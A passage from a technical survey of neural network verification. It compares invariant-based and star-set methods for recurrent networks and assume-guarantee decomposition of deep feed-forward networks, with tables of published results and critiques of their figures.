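2. If the image lies inside P, then P is an invariant, and every later value also lies inside it for as long as the same condition on the inputs applies.
3. If not, move each face of P outwards just far enough to take in the image. Then cut the result down to the smallest box that contains all the corners of P and its image.
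4. Repeat with the larger polytope. If it becomes so large that it may include wrong answers, give up, move one step ahead exactly, and try again from there.

The two-unit layer that turns by 45 degrees, without inputs, shows how this can work. If the search starts from the diamond in which |p| + |q| is at most 1, the diamond's image is a square with corners at (±0.64, ±0.64), so the limit on |p| + |q| has to rise to 1.27. The box in step 3 keeps |p| and |q| below 1, which makes the new polytope an octagon. The octagon contains its own image, so one enlargement is enough. But if the search starts from a box, it never finds an invariant, because moving faces outwards does not create faces in new directions and every enlargement only gives a larger box.

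Zhang and colleagues also considered the convex hull, the smallest polytope that contains both P and its image. It is tighter, but it takes more computation and may need more rounds to converge, or may never converge.

They tested 30 ranges of motion values with a limit of 100 minutes each. They compared invariants with exact tracking, with a method that merges nearby polytopes and separates them again if the result is inconclusive, and with two versions of NNV. NNV describes the reachable values by limits on a set of coefficients, which avoids listing every face. The table shows how many ranges each method settled, whether by a proof or a violation. (Zhang and colleagues give a total of 25 for merging, although their figures for the three groups add up to 26.)

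| Ranges | Exact tracking | Merging | Invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 simple | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 harder, positive | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 harder, negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

The 19 simple ranges don't test invariants, since bounding each unit separately was enough to settle them. On the eight harder positive ranges, invariants settled twice as many as exact tracking did, in an average of 19 minutes instead of 52. The main difficulty on these ranges was the number of polytopes, and an invariant removes the need to follow many of them. On the three negative ranges, the difficulty was the number of faces, which reached about 100,000 within the first 15 steps. An invariant cannot help if the polytope it starts from is already too complex to handle. NNV settled these three ranges in half a second on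 average.

A second property requires the network to answer correctly even if one motion value points the other way. Invariants settled 23 of 48 cases in an average of 804 seconds each, and the exact version of NNV settled 29 in an average of 30 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues also report four cases that only invariants settled and four that only NNV settled, but the two totals would then be equal. They expected to be able to combine invariants with merging, but found that doing so often made the results worse. Merged polytopes are larger to begin with, so they are more likely to grow past the safe region before they become invariants.

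The task suits the method because it has only a few phases, and in each one a fixed condition on the inputs holds for many steps. Zhang and colleagues built separate invariants for the motion phase and the answer phase. The first phase needs none, because its inputs are constant and its stored values can be computed in advance. They also trained the network to be easy to verify, which made it much smaller. Their polytope software rounds its numbers, and they judge the errors insignificant. Spacer, a tool that calculates exactly, handled variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours. The network had only seven memory units, but the number of polytope faces was already unmanageable for some inputs.

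### Invariants without a horizon

Limits that rise with time cannot prove a property that must hold forever, because they eventually exceed any threshold. Proving such a property requires an invariant that is a fixed set of values. The stacked layers in the first example have no such invariant, since their values grow without bound. The layer that turns by 45 degrees has one, but it is not a box.

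Much of the work on this case concerns networks that control a simulated environment, which also carries information from one step to the next. This makes the problem hard even when the network has no memory units. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a feed-forward ReLU network reaches a given kind of state. The search for an invariant therefore has to be incomplete, whether or not the controller is recurrent.

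*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) proposes an algorithm for networks with several recurrent layers. It works backwards from the last layer to the first. For each recurrent layer, it takes a set of allowed stored values and finds which inputs from the layer below are certain to keep the stored values inside that set. These inputs become the allowed values for the layer below.

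A simple example is the unit v(t) = max(0, 0.5 · v(t−1) + x(t)), with allowed values from 0 to 6. Every input up to 3 keeps the unit in that range, so the layer below must never output more than 3. If the recurrent weight is 1 instead of 0.5, the unit adds up its inputs, and only zero or negative inputs are certain to keep it in range. The layer below must then never output a positive number, a condition few useful networks would meet.

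Once the algorithm reaches the first layer, it computes every action the network could take when the environment is in a safe state and all the stored values are allowed. If none of these actions can move the environment out of the safe states, the property holds forever. Otherwise, the property may still hold. Suppose a controller must keep a pole within a certain angle. The safe states then include one where the pole is at the limit and falling so fast that no action could keep it within the angle. The check fails because of that state, even if the controller never lets the pole reach it. A proof would need a smaller set of states that also limits the pole's speed, but the algorithm does not search for one.

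Hosseini and Lomuscio's sets can have any shape that linear inequalities can describe, so they can keep relations between units in the same layer. But the algorithm uses a separate set for each layer and another for the environment, and it must allow every combination of values from these sets. It can therefore lose relations between layers, just as a box loses relations between units. Their paper is a three-page abstract without experiments. A later method by Hosseini and colleagues keeps all these relations by computing the network's stored values and the environment's state together, but its description grows with each step.

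## Measured effect of more memory units and layers

Small invented networks can show why linear limits fail as units and layers are added, but not how often this happens in trained networks. The main measurements come from Jacoby and colleagues, who ran their invariant tool, RnnVerify, on six networks of different shapes. Three years later, another group ran a different method on the same six networks and got a different ranking.

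### The RnnVerify experiments

Jacoby and colleagues trained the networks to tell 20 speakers apart, using VCTK, a dataset of recorded English speech. Each network has 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 memory units, five ordinary layers of 32 neurons, and 20 outputs. Only the small recurrent part at the front varies, so the totals range from just 222 to 228 neurons.

Combining 25 random input points with horizons from 2 to 20 steps gives 6 × 25 × 19 = 2,850 queries. Unlike in real speech, the same point is repeated at every step, but each of its numbers may change by up to 0.01, independently at each step. Each query checks whether such changes can raise the score of the second-place label to that of the winning label at the last step. This property is weaker than the usual definition of local robustness, because a label in third place or lower could overtake the winner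 without violating it.

RnnVerify finished every query, with a median time of 5.39 seconds, a mean of 48.67 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It proved 1,919 properties, or 67%, and left 931 inconclusive.

To compare RnnVerify with unrolling, Jacoby and colleagues trained a seventh, smaller network, because the unrolling tool, RNSVerify, could not handle the other six. Both tools proved every property tested on this network for horizons up to 20, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the horizon. In a separate test with 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds and RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours, so RnnVerify was at least 34,000 times faster. That figure comes from a single query on a network small enough for linear invariants to succeed every time, so it measures RnnVerify's speed only in cases where its method works.

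### Proofs by network shape

The next table gives the number of proofs out of 25 at selected horizons, and the total over all 19 horizons, out of 475.

| Recurrent layers | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 units | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 units | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| One of 4 units | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
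| 4 and 2 units | 25 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 units | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| One of 8 units | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

In these results, adding memory units to the same layer reduces the number of proofs more than putting them in a second layer. With four memory units in total, the network that splits them over two layers has 475 proofs, while the single-layer network has 336. With eight units, the counts are 240 and 64. Adding a second layer of two units to a layer of four reduced the number of proofs by only seven. The pattern is consistent with the difficulty of finding limits for units that feed each other, since a single layer of eight units has 64 weights between stored values and new ones, while two layers of four have 32.

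The number of proofs can also drop suddenly. For the network with one layer of eight units, it falls from 25 at two steps to 5 at three and 2 at four, then stays at 2 up to the longest horizon. For the network with two layers of four, it falls from 25 at six steps to 9 at seven. A linear template can fail this abruptly when one more step rules out every slope tight enough to be useful. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the general decline to limits that keep rising with time while the neurons' real values mostly do not.

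This ranking is unreliable because the experiment tested only one trained network of each shape, and another training run might have produced a network with larger margins or smaller recurrent weights. The experiment also did not control for robustness. If small perturbations really do change the eight-unit network's label, a sound tool cannot prove otherwise, and the 64 proofs would reflect the network rather than the method. RnnVerify's inconclusive results do not distinguish real violations from limits of the method, so all 931 inconclusive queries could in principle have been real violations.

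### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that last possibility in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* by running a more precise method on the same queries. The method uses star sets, the representation that NNV uses. A star set consists of a centre point, a list of directions, and a multiplier for each direction, with linear inequalities that limit which multipliers can occur together. It can represent any bounded region that has flat faces and is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Multiplying the set by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the directions, and adding a new input only appends that input's directions and multipliers.

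The one-unit network v(t) = max(0, v(t−1) + x(t)), with inputs between −3 and 3, shows how the exact mode works. Let a₁ be the multiplier for the first input. The ReLU is on if a₁ is at least 0 and off otherwise, so the method keeps two star sets after the first step. In one, the stored value is a₁ and a₁ lies between 0 and 3. In the other, the value is 0 and a₁ lies between −3 and 0. The second input brings a multiplier a₂, and each of the two sets can split again. With n memory units and T steps, there can be up to 2ⁿᵀ sets of stored values, the same number as the on-off patterns of the unrolled network. (The hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu cover the same pieces in a single description, with a two-valued multiplier in place of each split.)

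When a set reaches a forbidden output, the inequalities on its multipliers define exactly the input sequences that lead there. The exact mode can therefore return every counterexample, while most tools return one.

The approximate mode never splits. For each undecided ReLU it introduces a new multiplier b and ties it to the ReLU's input by three inequalities. In the one-unit example they are

b ≥ 0,  b ≥ a₁,  b ≤ (a₁ + 3)/2

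These describe a triangle, the smallest region with straight sides that contains the ReLU's graph on that range. It has half the area of the region between the two parallel lines that Lin and Hong use. Because b remains tied to a₁, stored values stay matched to their first inputs in later steps, so the method keeps relations between memory units that separate limits on each unit would lose.

The method uses a description that grows with the horizon. Tran and colleagues call the method an alternative to unrolling, and it does avoid building the unrolled network, but each step adds 40 multipliers for the new input. By step 20 there are 800, not counting any for undecided ReLUs.

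To draw each triangle, the method needs the lowest and highest value of the sum entering the ReLU. Finding them exactly takes two linear programs per neuron. A much faster estimate uses only the separate range of each multiplier and ignores the inequalities between them. A relaxation factor between 0% and 100% sets the share of undecided neurons that get the fast estimate. (The printed algorithm appears to have this the wrong way round, since it optimises the ranges of that share instead of estimating them.)

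The method is meant to use its linear programs on the neurons with the largest triangles, but it scores a neuron with a range from l to u as u(u − l)/2, while the triangle's area is −lu/2. A ReLU with a range of −0.1 to 3 scores 4.65, though its triangle has an area of only 0.15. One with a range of −2 to 2 scores 4, and its triangle has an area of 2. The ranking can therefore favour a neuron that contributes very little error.

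### The same six networks with star sets

Tran and colleagues tested their method on the same networks, 25 inputs and horizons, with the same perturbation of 0.01, and reran RnnVerify on their own computer. They require the winning label to stay the same, which is stricter than the runner-up version of the property, so a proof by their method also proves that version. They report results for all six networks at horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, which makes 100 queries per network. The table shows the number of queries proved out of 100 and the mean time per query at 20 steps.

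| Recurrent layers | RnnVerify, proofs | Stars, no relaxation | Stars, full relaxation | RnnVerify, seconds | Stars, no relaxation, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 units | 100 | 97 | 93 | 4.98 | 0.08 |
| 2 and 2 units | 100 | 63 | 48 | 8.31 | 91.68 |
| One of 4 units | 63 | 97 | 93 | 150.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 and 2 units | 66 | 78 | 61 | 14.07 | 14.28 |
| 4 and 4 units | 49 | 96 | 61 | 2.61 | 509.02 |
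| One of 8 units | 8 | 76 | 42 | 14.37 | 10.60 |

The number of proofs no longer falls steeply as layers get wider. The network with one layer of four units does as well as the one with two, and the eight-unit network has 76 proofs, up from 8 with RnnVerify. The worst result is now 63 proofs, for the network with two layers of two units, on which RnnVerify had proved everything. The network with two layers of four units has 96. These counts show no simple pattern with width or depth. Size does not easily explain the difference between the two-layer networks, which is more likely a property of the particular trained networks.

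Without relaxation, adding a second recurrent layer slowed this method more than widening a single layer did, the reverse of what RnnVerify's proof counts suggested. A second layer raised the mean time at 20 steps from 0.08 to 92 seconds for the two-unit network. For the four-unit network, the time rose from 0.13 seconds to 14 with a second layer of two units and to 509 with a second layer of four. Widening a single layer from two to eight units raised it only to about 11 seconds. Six networks are too few to be conclusive, but they are enough to show that the effect of a network's shape depends heavily on the verifier.

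The approximate method achieves the speedup reported in the abstract, 100 to 5,000 times over earlier tools, on only some of the networks. On the one with two layers of four units, the unrelaxed version took about 195 times as long as RnnVerify at 20 steps, although it proved 21 properties and RnnVerify proved 8.

Full relaxation brings the time below half a second on every network in the table. It loses few proofs on the networks with a single layer of two or four units, but about a third or more on those with two layers of four units or with eight units. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss on 20 feed-forward queries about one ACAS Xu property, where unrelaxed stars proved ten and a version with half the ranges relaxed proved one.

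### How many inconclusive queries were settled

The appendix of the 2023 paper gives counts over all 19 horizons for every network except the one with two layers of two units, on which RnnVerify left no queries inconclusive. In the repeated run, RnnVerify proved 968 of the 1,900 queries on the four larger networks and left 932 inconclusive, one more than in 2020. The paper's text gives 1,241 proofs for these networks, which does not match its table.

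Without relaxation, star sets proved 1,666 of the same 1,900 queries. The two tools did not always prove the same queries, so the minimum gain has to be calculated separately at each horizon. For example, if RnnVerify proved 2 of 25 queries and star sets proved 22, star sets must have proved at least 20 of the 23 that RnnVerify left open. These minimum gains add up to the following.

| Recurrent layers | Left open by RnnVerify | Settled by stars, at least |
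|---|---|---|
| One of 4 units | 138 | 134 |
| 4 and 2 units | 145 | 53 |
| 4 and 4 units | 238 | 225 |
| One of 8 units | 411 | 301 |
| Total | 932 | 713 |

Assuming the star proofs are correct, at least 77% of the inconclusive queries were therefore true properties that RnnVerify's invariants were too weak to prove, and at most 219 were real violations. RnnVerify's sharp drop in proofs on the eight-unit network was mostly due to the linear template. At three steps, RnnVerify was down to 5 proofs, while the star method had 23.

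The remaining queries are unresolved because the approximate mode returns "unknown" when it fails, and Tran and colleagues report exact results only for the seventh, smaller network. The network with layers of 4 and 2 units stands out because stars are certain to have settled only 53 of its 145 open queries. It may be less robust than the others, or its second layer may make the triangles looser.

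### Doubts about the original proofs

The exact results on the small network contradict earlier ones. Jacoby and colleagues had reported the network robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 at 20 steps. Their table marks only 11 as not robust, but it lists eight counterexample sets for a twelfth. They also report that RnnVerify still classified all 25 inputs as robust when they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1.

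If those are counterexamples to the same property, RnnVerify is not sound in practice, despite its theoretical guarantee. But the properties in the two papers may differ. The 2020 queries compare the winning label only with the runner-up. Tran and colleagues name the labels for just one of their counterexamples, in which label 10 can overtake label 1 on the first input, and they do not say whether label 10 was the runner-up. RNSVerify, an exact tool that uses no invariants, also proved every property on this network in 2020. A difference between the properties would explain that agreement, as would an error in how the 2020 experiments set up the queries for both tools, but a mistake in RnnVerify's invariants would not.

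The test with a change of 1 is harder to explain away, because perturbations that large would probably let the runner-up catch up in some cases. Jacoby and colleagues noticed that some of their counts rose with the horizon, although they expected them only to fall, and traced this to numerical instability in the solvers. RnnVerify's proofs are best treated as unconfirmed until somebody reruns the 2020 queries with an exact tool and publishes the counterexamples. The top two rows of the 2020 table are the most doubtful. On the network with two layers of two units, RnnVerify claimed all 25 proofs at 20 steps, and stars confirmed 9. The other 16 are unknown and may still be correct.

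The same experiment shows how an exact method's work grows with the number of steps on a trained recurrent network. For ten of the 25 inputs, a single star set was enough even at 20 steps, because no ReLU required splitting it. For the hardest input, the number of sets was 3 at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20. These are Fibonacci numbers, so the count grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step, which is exponential but far slower than the worst case. The time for that input rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. The average over all inputs at 20 steps was about 25 seconds, roughly a tenth of RNSVerify's, and two inputs accounted for 87% of the total time.

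### Support in current tools

NNV has supported recurrent networks since its second version. In 2023, *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* extended its star sets to LSTM networks. The third version appeared in 2026. Tumlin and colleagues compare 16 verification tools and mark three, including NNV, as supporting recurrent networks and 14 as supporting feed-forward ones. For what they call time-dependent networks, the new version also lets sequence length vary within a fixed range, while earlier versions required all sequences to have the same length.

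The NNV3 paper's evaluation covers graph networks, video classifiers, fairness and changes to the weights, but has no measurements on recurrent networks. The paper presents the evaluation as a demonstration of feasibility and leaves scaling studies to other papers. The closest case is a classifier for four-frame videos, which has no memory units. NNV3 proved the classifier robust on 7 of 10 clips. According to the paper, each extra frame enlarges the set and the computation it requires. NNV3 does not yet support attention, which transformers rely on, or autoregressive networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs.

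NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode that works by sampling, so its running time depends on how long the network takes to run rather than on the number of undecided neurons. For an object detector, 9,230 samples per property gave 99.9% confidence that a new input drawn in the same way would have at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and the inputs that make an attack succeed may be in the remaining 0.1%.

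A related tool, StarV, reimplements the star methods in Python, including those from a 2025 journal article on recurrent networks by Choi and colleagues. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, adds support for LSTM cells and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative), and a sparse star set that saves memory by leaving out redundant directions. On two MNIST networks, one LSTM and one GRU, the tool certified the most images when it computed ranges by linear programming. The bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA matched it at small perturbations but certified fewer images at larger ones, and POPQORN certified the fewest. These tests used sequences of two steps, and at that length even RnnVerify had proved all 25 properties for every network shape.

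Hosseini and colleagues report that their method verifies fixed-horizon properties of recurrent controllers about ten times faster than earlier work. If verification time grows 1.62 times per step, as on the hardest speaker-recognition input, a tenfold speedup would allow about five more steps in the same time.

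## Cutting a feed-forward network into separately verified parts

An inductive invariant reduces verification over a long sequence to a single time step, but the verifier still has to handle the whole network within that step. Another way to shrink the problem is to cut the network between two layers, prove something about each part, and combine the proofs. Most results on this approach are for feed-forward networks.

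### The rule for joining two proofs

Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each part of a system a contract, which states what the part assumes of its inputs and what it guarantees of its outputs. Let ⟨A, N, G⟩ stand for the claim that every input satisfying A makes N produce an output satisfying G. For a network that consists of N₁ followed by N₂, the rule is:

If ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ hold, then ⟨A, N₁ followed by N₂, G⟩ holds.

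N₁ guarantees the interface condition I, and N₂ assumes it. The rule is sound because any input satisfying A gives a value at the cut that satisfies I, and any value satisfying I gives an output that satisfies G. For more than two parts, we apply the rule repeatedly.

Suppose N₁ computes y = 2x + 1 for x between 0 and 3, N₂ computes max(0, y − 4), and N₂'s output must not exceed 5. N₁ produces values from 1 to 7, and N₂'s output stays within its limit as long as y is at most 9. The interface condition y ≤ 8 therefore completes the proof, and any other upper limit from 7 to 9 would also work. N₁'s output can exceed any limit below 7, while a limit above 9 would allow values of y that push N₂'s output past 5.

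If the property is true, the exact set of values that N₁ can produce works as an interface condition, but practical tools look for something simpler, as they do with invariants. One advantage of an interface condition over an inductive invariant is that values cross the cut only once, so the condition does not have to be preserved from one step to the next.

Cutting a network in two can greatly reduce the number of on-off patterns to check. A network with 40 undecided ReLUs has up to 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, while two halves with 20 each have up to 2 × 2²⁰ in total, or about 2.1 million. The actual reduction in work is smaller, because the verifier has to prove every limit in I, and a loose I can leave more ReLUs undecided in the second half than before the cut.

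The method comes from the verification of programs that run several processes at once. In 1981 Misra and Chandy published a way to prove properties of networks of processes, and in 1985 Stark published a proof technique for rely-guarantee properties ("rely-guarantee" is another name for the same idea).

### What a cut can lose

Suppose N₁ takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs it twice, as a = x and b = x, and N₂ computes a − b. The output is always 0. The tightest box at the cut bounds a and b separately between −1 and 1. It includes a = 1 and b = −1, so the second proof can only show that the output lies between −2 and 2. With the interface condition a = b, the second proof could show that the output is exactly 0.

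The box is already as tight as a box can be, so tightening the output bound requires splitting the input range rather than finding better bounds on a and b. If a verifier divides the range of x into k equal pieces and treats each one separately, the bound on the output shrinks to ±2/k, so 20 pieces are enough to show that the output stays within 0.1 of zero. But if ten independent inputs each needed 20 pieces, there would be 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion.

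The interface could instead include limits on the differences between pairs of values, as the larger invariant templates do. A convolutional layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32 values has 16,384 outputs, which form about 134 million pairs. A tool therefore needs a way to identify the relations that matter, or it has to leave most of them out.

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured how much the loss of relations can weaken verification. One of their methods divides a network's weight matrices between two graphics processors (GPUs). Within each divided stretch of layers, it bounds the intermediate neurons by separate intervals instead of tracing them back to the input. They compared the results with those from a single GPU on three handwritten-digit networks with layers of 256 neurons.

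| Network | Divided stretches | Change in lower bound | Change in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×2 | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 256×4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256×6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds stayed sound, but those for the deepest network were far too loose to prove anything useful. A cut with a box condition should lose less precision, because it drops relations only at the cut, and the method inside each part can still keep them. But the example with a and b shows that even one cut can make a proof fail.

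### Contracts around networks and inside them

Early compositional work on neural networks treated the whole network as one component of a larger system. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe a car whose network classifies traffic lights. The property to verify is that the car stops within three seconds when the light is red. One contract guarantees that the brakes and the vehicle bring the speed to zero within three seconds if the network outputs red. The other guarantees that the network outputs the right colour.

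No verifier can prove the second contract for every possible image, so Păsăreanu and colleagues restrict it to regions of inputs. They group training inputs that lie close together and share a label, then use a verifier to check whether the network gives that label throughout the region around each group. They had earlier tried this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs. The verifier proved that the network never gives a wrong label in 125 regions and never gives particular wrong labels in another 52. In one of these regions, the network outputs "clear of conflict" for every input whose five rescaled numbers differ from those of a given centre by at most 0.28 in total.

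The resulting proof about the system holds only while the inputs stay inside the proven regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose monitors that detect inputs outside those regions while the system runs and trigger a fail-safe action.

Later work keeps the division between the network and its surroundings. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) puts the controller and the vehicle's motion in one part and the camera and vision network in the other, because the vision network is the hardest component to analyse precisely. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) reports a proof, carried out in a general-purpose theorem prover, about a system with a neural controller. The paper credits this result to the functional interface of Vehicle, a tool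 that lets the rest of the proof use the network's specification.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues moved the condition inside the network in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their tool, Prophecy, looks for patterns of ReLUs in a hidden layer, such as "these neurons are on and those are off", that occur with a particular output. Such a pattern can serve as an interface condition. One proof shows that the inputs produce the pattern, and another shows that the pattern leads to the output. Duong and colleagues, who later built a rival tool, write that Prophecy learns its patterns from training data with a computationally intensive decision-tree algorithm, and that a person has to choose the layer. They also write that its published results cover a few samples of small networks such as ACAS Xu. A 2021 method by Ivanov and colleagues divides the task instead of the network,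 for example by treating each segment of a race track separately.

### Why GPU memory limits depth

Much of the recent interest in cutting networks comes from a shortage of memory. The fastest verifiers run on GPUs, which usually have less memory than the computers they are installed in. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues offered a choice of machines with a 16 GB GPU, a 24 GB GPU or no GPU, and the top eight tools all used the 24 GB GPU.

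When a verifier works backwards from one layer to an earlier one, it needs a coefficient for each pair of neurons across the two layers. For two layers of 16,384 neurons each, a full table has about 268 million coefficients, which take 1.1 GB at four bytes each. With convolutional layers, many of the coefficients are zero, and good tools avoid storing those. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slope of the lower line at each undecided ReLU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes, rather than the network's weights, were the memory bottleneck during splitting. A deeper network has more ReLUs and so more slopes.

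Duong and colleagues measured the effect on residual networks, in which each block's input also bypasses the block's main layers. They trained image classifiers of increasing depth and tried to verify ten robustness properties of each, using a 24 GB GPU. The table shows how many were proved, and a dash means the tool ran out of memory on all ten.

| Residual blocks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN |
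|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | – | – | 7 |
| 18 | – | – | 8 |
| 36 | – | – | 6 |

CoVeNN, the paper's own tool, used NeuralSAT as its internal verifier here. Up to nine blocks, it proved no more than NeuralSAT did alone, so its advantage on these networks came entirely from fitting into memory. Moving the other tools to ordinary memory didn't help, because either the operating system stopped them or a single round of computing bounds took more than 30 minutes.

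### How CoVeNN works

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, present CoVeNN as a framework around an existing verifier. The verifier does all the proving, and CoVeNN decides where to cut and which interface conditions to try. Each condition is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every value at the cut. The method has six steps:

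1. **Choose the cuts.** CoVeNN prefers cuts at the inputs of layers, which existing verifiers handle well, and cuts that few values cross. It also prefers late cuts and the largest parts that the verifier can manage, which keeps the number of parts low.
2. **Compute coarse bounds.** The verifier bounds the outputs of the first part, uses that box as the input condition for the second, and so on. If the last box satisfies the property, the proof is complete.
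3. **Sample.** For each part except the last, CoVeNN searches by gradient descent for inputs that make each output as small or as large as possible.
4. **Guess tighter limits.** It picks limits between the sampled and the coarse ones, for a fixed number of neurons with the widest ranges.
5. **Check and repair the guesses.** The verifier tries to prove each guessed limit. If it can prove only a looser one, CoVeNN uses that.
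6. **Check the last part again.** If the property still fails, CoVeNN returns to step 3, for up to four rounds in the experiments.

The sampled range is always too narrow or exactly right, because it contains only values that the part really produces. The coarse range is always too wide or exactly right. The true range therefore lies between them, and a factor F between 0 and 1 sets the position of the guess:

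guessed lower limit = sampled lower − F · (sampled lower − coarse lower)

guessed upper limit = sampled upper + F · (coarse upper − sampled upper)

With F = 0 the guess is the sampled range, and with F = 1 it is the coarse one.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The property to verify is that output y₁ always exceeds output y₂. Two values cross the cut. The table uses their coarse, sampled and final ranges, and the formulas above with F = 0.5.

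| | First value at the cut | Second value at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse range | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Sampled range | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Guess | −3.5 to 3.5 | −7 to 7 |
| After repair | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

(The paper and the conference slides by Duong and colleagues print guesses of ±3 and ±5. No single F gives both, since the first needs F = 1/3 and the second F = 1/6.)

To repair the guessed limits, CoVeNN first runs the verifier to check whether the first value is at least −3.5. The verifier can prove only that the value plus 3.5 is at least −0.5, so the guess fails, but this result also proves that the value is at least −4. CoVeNN uses −4 as the lower limit and treats the upper limit the same way. The verifier proves the guessed limits for the second value, so they stay unchanged. The final box has an area of 8 × 14 = 112, compared with 200 for the coarse one, which lets the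 verifier prove that y₁ exceeds y₂.

A wrong guess therefore costs time but cannot make the proof unsound. CoVeNN never relies on a limit that the verifier has not proved.

### Results on 140 properties

Duong and colleagues report that CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing verifiers, on seven networks and 140 properties. Three of the networks are variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a small code and then rebuild it. Their properties require the rebuilt image to stay close to the original when the input changes slightly. The other four are residual classifiers, with ordinary robustness properties. Each query had a one-hour limit. The table shows the number of proofs out of 20, with a dash where a tool ran out of memory or time on every property.

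| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1–2 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | – | – | – | 19 | 2 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | – | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | – | – | 9 | 9 | 2 |
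| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | – | – | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | – | – | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 | |

The totals of 14, 45 and 95 match those in the conference slides. The total for α,β-CROWN, the counts for each network and the size of the GPU come from the version submitted for review.

The factor of nearly seven depends on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues looked for benchmarks that existing tools couldn't handle, and on five of the seven networks neither tool proved anything alone. On the residual network with six blocks, CoVeNN made no cut and proved the same number as NeuralSAT. The result still shows that cuts can extend verification to networks that otherwise don't fit into memory.

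Refinement (steps 3 to 6) helped some networks much more than others. On the base autoencoder, it tightened the bounds on about 91% of the neurons at the cut and raised the number of proofs from 3 to 20. On the residual network with 18 blocks, it tightened the bounds on only 6% of them, but the number of proofs still rose from 9 to 18. It added no proofs at 12 or 36 blocks, where the coarse boxes were either already good enough or too loose to fix within the limits. On the deep autoencoder, 15 of the 20 queries ran out of time during refinement.

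The number of neurons tightened in each round also affects how many properties CoVeNN can prove. Using NeuralSAT as its verifier, it proved 83 properties with 64 neurons per round and 95 with 128. With 256, the total fell to 91 or 92 because the extra checks used up the time. Changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the total by about one property.

The largest network has 110 layers, 109 of them convolutional according to the published list of its parts. A third of the layers in its blocks lie on the shortcuts, so the longest path passes through 74 layers. The network has only 706,000 weights, compared with 138 million for the VGGNet16 network in the competition. The experiments therefore show progress on depth and the number of neurons, but give little evidence about networks with very many weights.

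CoVeNN is only as sound as the verifier it uses. NeuralSAT's errors in the 2026 competition are a reason for caution, although they concern a later version and other networks. With α,β-CROWN in place of NeuralSAT, CoVeNN proved 59 properties. It proved 49 on the residual networks, compared with 51 using NeuralSAT, and 10 on the autoencoders, compared with 44. Most of the autoencoder proofs made with NeuralSAT therefore haven't been confirmed by a second verifier. Duong and colleagues attribute part of this gap to α,β-CROWN's limited support for one type of layer in the autoencoders, and add that they did not tune its settings as its developers would.

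### Saving memory without a cut

Without cutting a large network, one can also help it fit into memory by dividing only the storage of its weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried this as well as dividing the computation. Each of two GPUs holds half of every weight matrix, and the program assembles a full matrix just before using it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide, fully connected networks. This would hardly help with CoVeNN's largest residual network, whose memory problem comes from the coefficients and slopes. Its 706,000 weights take up less than 3 MB.

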